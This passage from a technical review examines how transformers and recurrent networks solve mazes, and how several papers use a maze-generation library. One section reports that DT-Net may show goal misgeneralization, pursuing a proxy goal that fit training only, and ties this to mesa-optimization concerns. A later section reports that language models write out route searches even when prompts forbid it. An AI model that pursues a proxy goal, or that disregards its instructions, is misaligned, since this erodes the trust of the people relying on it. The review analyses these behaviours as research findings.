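In Stan, opening a connection worked in 35 percent of cases. The size of the edit also matters. Most additions worked less well when the team set features to a fixed value of 10 instead of an observed maximum. The paper shows maxima for both models for only one connection, where Terry's feature peaks at 4.7 and Stan's at 12.0, so 10 is far above the normal range of Terry's feature.

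The paper's second main finding is that opening connections worked better than closing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. However, only Terry's results support this. All of Stan's removals failed, which the team attributes to the inputs being too long. Each input contained an extra connection for the edit to remove, and Stan cannot handle more connections than it saw in training. Its failures therefore don't show what happens when a connection feature is removed.

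Even in Terry, the two kinds of edit were asymmetric. An addition writes the feature at full strength at every semicolon, about two dozen times in a maze of ordinary length. A removal in effect erases it once, because the feature is almost always zero everywhere else. After a removal, the tokens for the two cells also remain in the adjacency list, where later layers could in principle still use them.

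The test mazes probably differed too. In a loop-free maze, closing a connection on the route leaves no route, so a removal that should produce a different path has to start from a maze with a loop. The extra connection in the removal inputs is consistent with this. If the removal tests did use mazes with loops, they started from a kind of maze Terry had never trained on, while the addition tests started from a familiar kind. Scoring only the mazes Terry had solved beforehand reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A fairer comparison would use the same mazes for both edits and write an added connection at only one semicolon.

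Stan fails when the text lists one connection too many, but it can sometimes use the extra connection when an edit adds it as a feature, without adding any tokens. At least part of Stan's trouble with larger mazes therefore comes from the length of the input, and its later layers have some ability to work with more connections than they received in training.

### Whether this is a world model

Spies and colleagues took their definition of world models from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner: "structure-preserving, causally efficacious representations". The connection features fit this definition fairly well. Each one corresponds to a particular connection in the maze, so together they mirror its layout, and switching one on changes the path accordingly.

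Under this definition, a representation counts however little work the model did to obtain it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if the input does not already contain it in an equally simple form. For example, if a linear probe can recover it from the network, a linear function of the raw input must not be able to recover it too. It is "emergent" if it cannot be recovered just as simply from the output, and "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it.

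The maze features pass the last two tests. A path includes only the connections along the route, so nobody could recover the whole maze from it, and the additions show that the features have effects. The first test is harder to pass. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do not apply it to mazes, but the calculation is short. For a connection between cells *a* and *b*, counting how many of the two cell tokens before a semicolon are *a* or *b* gives 2 if the semicolon belongs to that connection and at most 1 otherwise. A weighted sum of the raw input with a threshold at 1.5 can therefore detect the connection as the feature does. At its own semicolon, a connection feature may be little more than a summary of the three tokens before it.

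A vector that holds the whole maze takes more computation to build than the features at the semicolons. To determine whether *a* and *b* are connected, the model must check whether any entry in the list contains both, and no single weighted sum over the whole list can do that. In a 2×2 block of cells, for example, the two horizontal connections involve the same four cells as the two vertical ones, and only the pairing differs. Probes read a map of the whole maze from jirpy's path-opening token in 2023, but nobody has shown that jirpy used it. Stan's and Terry's features have a demonstrated effect, but they are very close to the input.

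It is still unclear how the model gets from those features to the finished path. Spies and colleagues mainly examined the first of six layers, and the connection features were only a small part of what the SAE found there. Most features were more diffuse and harder to interpret, and some may carry information about more than a single connection.

### Other transformers that find paths in graphs

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) is the closest independent check. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with rotary encoding to find shortest paths in networks of 3 to 10 nodes, which could contain loops. The input was again a list of links in random order, each followed by a marker token. They relabelled the nodes at random for every example, so the model could not learn a fixed geometry as the maze models had.

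Much as in Stan and Terry, the marker following each link represented that link after the first layer. In the second layer, one type of head attended to the markers of links at the current node and another to the markers of links at the target. The vectors at the markers also reflected the shape of the whole network. The distance between two vectors correlated with the distance between their links in a spectral embedding, a standard method that gives nearby parts of a network similar coordinates.

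This suggested that a path could be found by repeatedly taking, from the current node, the link whose vector lies closest to those of the links at the target. Cohen and colleagues wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, which found a shortest path in 99.32 percent of test cases, compared with 99.42 percent for the transformer. They found no sign of the classical algorithms that build up shortest distances step by step. The attention patterns support the idea that the transformer follows the same procedure as the program, though the similar scores alone do not prove it. If Terry's semicolons also held such distances, they would contain far more than a copy of the input, and some of the diffuse features would be a natural place to look for them.

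*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found a different mechanism in transformers trained to search graphs. Each node's position holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and successive layers merge these sets until one connects the start to the goal. The researchers traced this pattern through the attention operations of trained models and did not find it in an untrained model. Transformers seem to have more than one way to find a path from a list of links, and the features in Stan and Terry are compatible with either mechanism.

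### A street map behind illegal moves

The maze transformers are given the map in the prompt, but a transformer trained on taxi rides has to learn the map from the rides. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on rides through Manhattan, giving them the origin, the destination and the turns taken so far. The best model, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99 percent of the time. But when the team reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained many streets that do not exist. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the true map.

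Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that model. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the model's vectors at least nine times out of ten. To test whether the model used this information, they "teleported" the taxi. With the taxi one move from the destination, they subtracted its intersection's direction from the vector and added the direction of another intersection, also one move away but requiring a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when the edit used random intersections and none without the edit.

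Each direction was the mean vector at an intersection minus the overall mean. Edits using directions from linear probes succeeded in at most 59 percent of cases, even though a probe could read the taxi's position with 98 percent accuracy. The best direction for reading a fact is evidently not always the best for changing it, which fits the trouble with probe edits in the maze models.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to crowding. The model represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its residual stream, with about 90 percent of their variation in 244 dimensions, so many of their directions overlap. Long rides that are still far from the destination almost never occurred in training, and on these rides the signal for the current position weakens. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become stronger than the signal for the right one, and the model makes a turn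 that would be legal at the wrong intersection. Continually strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Such crowding is less likely in Terry, which has 512 dimensions to represent at most 84 possible lattice connections.

Illegal moves are therefore poor evidence that a model has no map, including in the 2023 maze models, whose paths often went through walls. An accurate map does not guarantee good navigation. The taxi model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed it, more than 99 percent of moves were still legal, but 23 percent of the longest rides reached their destination, down from 94 percent.

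The quality of the map depended heavily on the training data. A model of the same size trained on near-shortest routes instead of random walks also had a working compass, but the researchers could reliably identify only 17 percent of intersections from its vectors.

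## What others have done with the library

The connection features that Spies and colleagues found show what a maze transformer stores in its first layer, but not how it turns this into a route. Other projects have used the library to study how models find routes by changing the mazes, the training objective or the input format and observing how the models' answers change.

### Dead-end filling

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues asked whether networks that solve pictures of mazes have learned an algorithm. The study is only partly independent of the library's developers, since Ivanitskiy is a co-author and Knutson helped write the 2025 paper on the library. But the two networks it examined came from other groups, and both had a reputation for solving mazes much larger than those they had trained on.

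Both networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Given a picture *d* and an internal state *u*, each pass computes *u*<sub>*j*</sub> = *T*(*u*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, *d*), and a last step turns the final state into a black-and-white picture of the path. DT-Net runs for a chosen number of passes. PI-Net looks for a fixed point, a state *u*\* = *T*(*u*\*, *d*) that a further pass leaves unchanged. The networks can make more passes on a larger maze without retraining.

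The training set held 50,000 pictures of 9×9 pixels, each showing a maze of 5×5 cells. No training maze had loops, and the start was always a dead end. With 3,000 passes, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99 pixels (50×50 cells), where a maze has a hundred times as many cells as a training maze. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59×59 pixels and got worse beyond that.

Earlier studies had varied only the size. Knutson and colleagues used the library to change two other things:

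- **The start.** When the start could be any cell, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net. Some of these starts were still dead ends, so the networks did even worse on the unfamiliar kind. Accuracy fell as the start gained neighbours, and extra passes didn't help.
- **Loops.** Accuracy dropped quickly for both networks as percolation rose above zero. DT-Net's answers stopped changing after 30 passes, so more computation could not rescue them.

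When DT-Net made mistakes on mazes with loops, it typically left the loops in its answer. Dead-end filling, the classic algorithm that repeatedly fills in dead ends until only the path is left, makes the same mistake. Every cell in a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the algorithm never fills it.

The 3×3 maze used earlier to illustrate the text format is an example. The start is (1,0), the target is (2,0), and the only other dead end is (0,2). Filling that cell leaves the correct path of eight cells. Opening the wall between (0,1) and (0,2) gives (0,2) a second neighbour, so no dead end is left to fill. The maze then has two equally short routes, and the algorithm returns all nine cells, which is both routes combined.

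Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values and compared the results with DT-Net's. The two agreed on 98.8 percent of mazes, including those where both were wrong. Agreement on wrong answers is more informative, because any two correct solvers agree on a loop-free maze. PI-Net's pictures often looked like the algorithm's with pieces of the path missing, so its exact agreement was low.

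DT-Net has not quite learned dead-end filling. Its output closely matches the algorithm's on mazes whose start is a dead end, as in training. The algorithm also solves mazes whose start has several neighbours, because it fills the side branches and keeps the start, but DT-Net fails on more than a quarter of small mazes when the start can be anywhere. Knutson and colleagues therefore say that the network approximately emulates the algorithm. They compared the final pictures, not the intermediate steps.

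They also suggest that the failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a model remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. "Find the shortest path" and "remove everything that leads nowhere" produce the same picture for every maze without loops. They differ only in mazes with loops, where DT-Net does the second. This is close to the concern about mesa-optimization that motivated the library. But DT-Net carries out a procedure with a limited range, and the experimental results can be explained without assuming that it represents a goal.

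The researchers also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different percolation values, which added loops to the training data. Raising the value from 0 to just 0.01 greatly improved accuracy across the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. A loop-free maze of this size has 5×5 cells and 16 inner walls, so the chance that at least one wall opens is 1 − 0.99<sup>16</sup>. About 15 percent of the training mazes should therefore contain loops, which is more than the tiny fraction the researchers describe. The retrained networks were worse at scaling up to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm that the researchers could identify.

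When run for many passes, PI-Net always settled at a fixed point, but DT-Net mostly ended up alternating between two states. It did so on all 100 of the 39×39 mazes and still solved them. Explanations that describe such networks as converging on a solution are therefore incomplete. A rule that stops the network once its state stops changing would never stop DT-Net on these mazes.

### Predicting the path in any order

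A transformer that writes a path cell by cell is normally trained on next-token prediction. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues at Meta (2024) suspected that this objective limited how well models solve mazes. They compared it with MLM-U, which hides a random part of the path and trains the model to predict the whole hidden part at once.

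For a sequence *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, next-token training minimizes

*L*<sub>next</sub> = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *P*(*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>),

so the model always predicts one token from everything before it. MLM-U minimizes

*L*<sub>MLM-U</sub> = −E<sub>*μ*</sub> log *P*(hidden tokens | visible tokens),

where *μ*, the share of path tokens to hide, is drawn afresh between 0 and 1. The description of the maze always stays visible. Sometimes the model has to fill one gap in a nearly complete path, and sometimes it has to produce the entire path. It also has to work backwards, from later cells to earlier ones. In testing, both kinds of model wrote the path from left to right, one token at a time.

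Each model had 8 million parameters and trained on 100,000 RDFS mazes of a single size. These are the percentages of unseen mazes for which the whole path was correct:

| Cells | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| MLM-U | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

Nolte and colleagues draw on an explanation by Bachmann and Nagarajan. During next-token training, the model sees the correct path up to the current cell. In the middle of a corridor, the next cell is the one open neighbour the path has not yet visited, so predicting it takes no planning. Only the forks require the model to look ahead, and they make up a small part of the loss. The 2023 hallway model fits this account well, since it followed corridors reliably but often got the first step wrong.

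The benefit of MLM-U seems to depend on the model seeing scattered pieces of the path, including later ones. Looking several steps ahead, the explanation the paper's title suggests, does not seem to be enough. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers changed the masking to hide everything after a random point in the path, which still forces the model to predict many steps ahead. On 10×10 mazes of another type, the model then got fewer than 4 percent of paths right, against 98.5 percent with ordinary MLM-U. Perhaps the easy cases with small gaps teach the model the local rules it needs for the hard ones.

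The models in this comparison also differed in architecture. The MLM-U models had an encoder, which reads the visible tokens, and a separate decoder, which predicts the hidden ones, while the next-token models had only a decoder. Nolte and colleagues tried next-token training with the encoder-decoder design on 10×10 mazes, and it did worse than the decoder-only design, so the baseline used the better of the two. They did not try MLM-U without the encoder. The results also depended on numerical precision, since storing position encodings in 32 bits instead of 16 raised MLM-U's score on 30×30 mazes from 40 to 93.8 percent.

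The amount of data may matter most. On 10×10 mazes, the next-token model overfit: it learned its training set, but its accuracy on new mazes stalled at around half. MLM-U turns the same maze into a new puzzle each time it draws a new mask, so it gets far more out of 100,000 examples. The library can generate millions of small mazes in a few hours, and a next-token model trained on that many might do much better. The table establishes only that MLM-U has a large advantage when the number of mazes is fixed.

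The MLM-U models also did not learn a method that works for mazes of any size. Nolte and colleagues trained models on 20×20 mazes and tested them on 10×10 mazes written with the same tokens. MLM-U solved none of them, while the next-token model solved 21 percent. When the researchers placed each small maze in the corner of a random 20×20 maze, MLM-U solved all of them. MLM-U therefore failed because the descriptions were shorter than those it was trained on, and Stan had a similar problem with input length.

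Nolte and colleagues also conclude that transformers may represent a maze and still struggle to plan a path through it. They cite Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who found that probes can decode a maze from a transformer's internal state. The conclusion is plausible, but Nolte and colleagues' own results do not show it, because they never probed their models. The next-token model that fails on 10×10 mazes may represent them well but be unable to search for a path, or it may represent them poorly. Probing both kinds of model on the same mazes would distinguish these explanations, and the library makes that experiment easy to run.

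### The same maze as a list and as a grid

Large language models have been trained on plenty of text about mazes, but not on this format in particular. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, reasoned that a model with a true internal map should solve a maze equally well however the prompt presents it. They gave four language models the same mazes in two text formats, as a list of connections and as a grid of characters marking walls and open cells. The library supplied 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9, with the start and target in opposite corners.

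With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning first, the models found this percentage of paths:

| | List, 5×5 | Grid, 5×5 | List, 9×9 | Grid, 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

When not asked to reason, Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the 5×5 mazes in either format, and Gemini solved 8 percent of those given as lists. Li and colleagues concluded that the models rely on strategies tied to one format and lack a robust spatial world model. They acknowledged that their evidence is only behavioural, so the models could have a map that they fail to use.

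Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the one stored path exactly, but two routes can easily tie for shortest in these mazes. The mazes include percolation at *p* = 0.2, which gives an average of 3.2 independent loops on a 5×5 lattice and 12.8 on a 9×9 one. The strict scoring lowers the results by an unknown amount, probably more on large mazes. It can hardly explain the whole gap between formats, though, because Gemini matched the stored path in 86 percent of the same 5×5 mazes when it had the list.

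The grid scores are also oddly similar. On 5×5 mazes, all four models scored between 26 and 34 percent, although their scores on lists ranged from 30 to 86 percent. Gemini also scored 34 percent on grids when the prompt didn't ask it to reason. Something in the task may be limiting scores across these different models and prompts. The paper's sample grid has one character per cell and uses some cells as walls. In maze-dataset mazes, the walls lie between cells, so an accurate character grid of a 5×5 maze needs 11 characters on each side. A grid like the sample would lose part of the maze. If the models were given an 11×11 grid instead, coordinates read directly from it wouldn't match the stored path.

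GPT-5-mini's results raise the same doubt about the lists. In a second task, Li and colleagues asked which of two cells was closer to a third by the shortest route through the maze. On 5×5 mazes GPT-5-mini answered all 200 questions correctly, typically by writing out the shortest paths and comparing them, but it scored only 30 percent when asked for a path. A model that can find shortest paths to compare them should also be able to give one when asked, so the low score is probably due more to the prompt or the scoring than to the model's grasp of the maze.

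The second task also repeated a question to test whether models reuse their earlier work. Gemini and GPT-5-mini mostly solved it from scratch again, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the models do not build up spatial knowledge. However, recalculating is a safe way to answer, and DeepSeek-Chat's accuracy on the same 5×5 question rose from 50 percent the first time to 84 percent the second.

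All four models were small or older, and later models have overtaken them. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested newer models on 100 maze images from a different generator, accepting any answer from a list of up to 50 shortest paths. GPT-5.5 solved 96. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 31 of the images, but 90 of the same mazes as text grids. Walls do fill whole cells in these grids, so the grids show the mazes exactly. A capable model can evidently handle character grids fairly well, which makes the low grid scores of Li and colleagues look even more like a product of their set-up.

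With no reasoning budget, GPT-5.5 solved only 15 of the images. Rodríguez Salgado found that models turn the picture into a text grid and then try out routes step by step in writing, even when the prompt forbids it. The evidence is clearest for the Claude models, whose reasoning was visible. These models do much of their searching in written reasoning, whereas the maze transformers have no scratchpad and must do any planning inside the network.

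Long routes remain hard for language models. GPT-5.5 solved one of the seven 20×20 mazes that had a route. A harder test, Maze-Hard, uses 30×30 grids with solutions of at least 110 cells. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of 200 of these mazes in April 2026. By October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 13 of a sample of 50.

Newer benchmarks avoid the scoring problem in two ways. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) points out that exact matching on Maze-Hard can reject a correct shortest path, and instead checks that an answer is connected, avoids walls and has the right length. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) gives language models only loop-free mazes, in four formats, so every choice at a fork is either right or wrong. The library supports both approaches. Knutson and colleagues had already accepted any valid shortest path.

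### A supply of mazes

Ivanitskiy and colleagues' 2025 paper on the library lists nine papers by other groups that used it. Besides the study by Nolte and colleagues, two concern imperative learning, which trains neural networks together with a symbolic reasoning component. Three concern diffusion models, which produce an answer by gradually removing noise, and one of these led to a system called VFScale. The others are a study of planning with images, the video benchmark MORSE-500, and *AlphaMaze* (2025), for which Dao and Vu generated 530,000 5×5 mazes to train a language model, partly by reinforcement learning. The list omits at least two other papers from 2025. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) used small mazes to train models that draw pictures as they reason. In *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025), Darlow and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 39×39 mazes and withheld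 position information from its attention so that it would have to build its own representation of the maze.

The work of Li and colleagues and two papers from October 2026 bring the total to fourteen. Eleven use the library only as a supply of mazes, in most cases to show that a new method beats an old one. *Continuous Thought Machines* and its successor, *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), fall between these and studies of how a network solves mazes. The newer network raised the share of fully solved mazes from 37.4 to 61.6 percent. Its attention also visibly moves along the route as it works, which is suggestive but does not test what the network depends on.

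The fourteenth paper, *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (Bai, Izermine and colleagues, 2026), does run such a test. It almost certainly used the library, since it follows VFScale's maze set-up and mentions "the library's A\* solver". Its flow models start from noise and refine the whole answer at once, keeping a blend of possible tokens at each position until the end, whereas ordinary discrete diffusion models commit to a token or leave a blank after every step. On 20×20 mazes, the flow model solved 71.4 percent with a single step, and the best discrete model solved 35.6 percent. With 512 steps, the flow model solved 92.9 percent and the best discrete model 99.1 percent.

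Bai and colleagues then looked at moments in mazes and Sudoku puzzles when the model did not yet rank the correct token first. They erased the support that this token had built up in earlier steps, without changing which token was top-ranked. In 232 of 261 cases, the model's next prediction then favoured the correct token less. The model was therefore using information about alternatives that it had not yet chosen. This recalls the 2023 guess that a maze transformer might extend several paths in parallel, although the alternatives here are tokens at single positions, and nobody has shown that they form whole competing routes.
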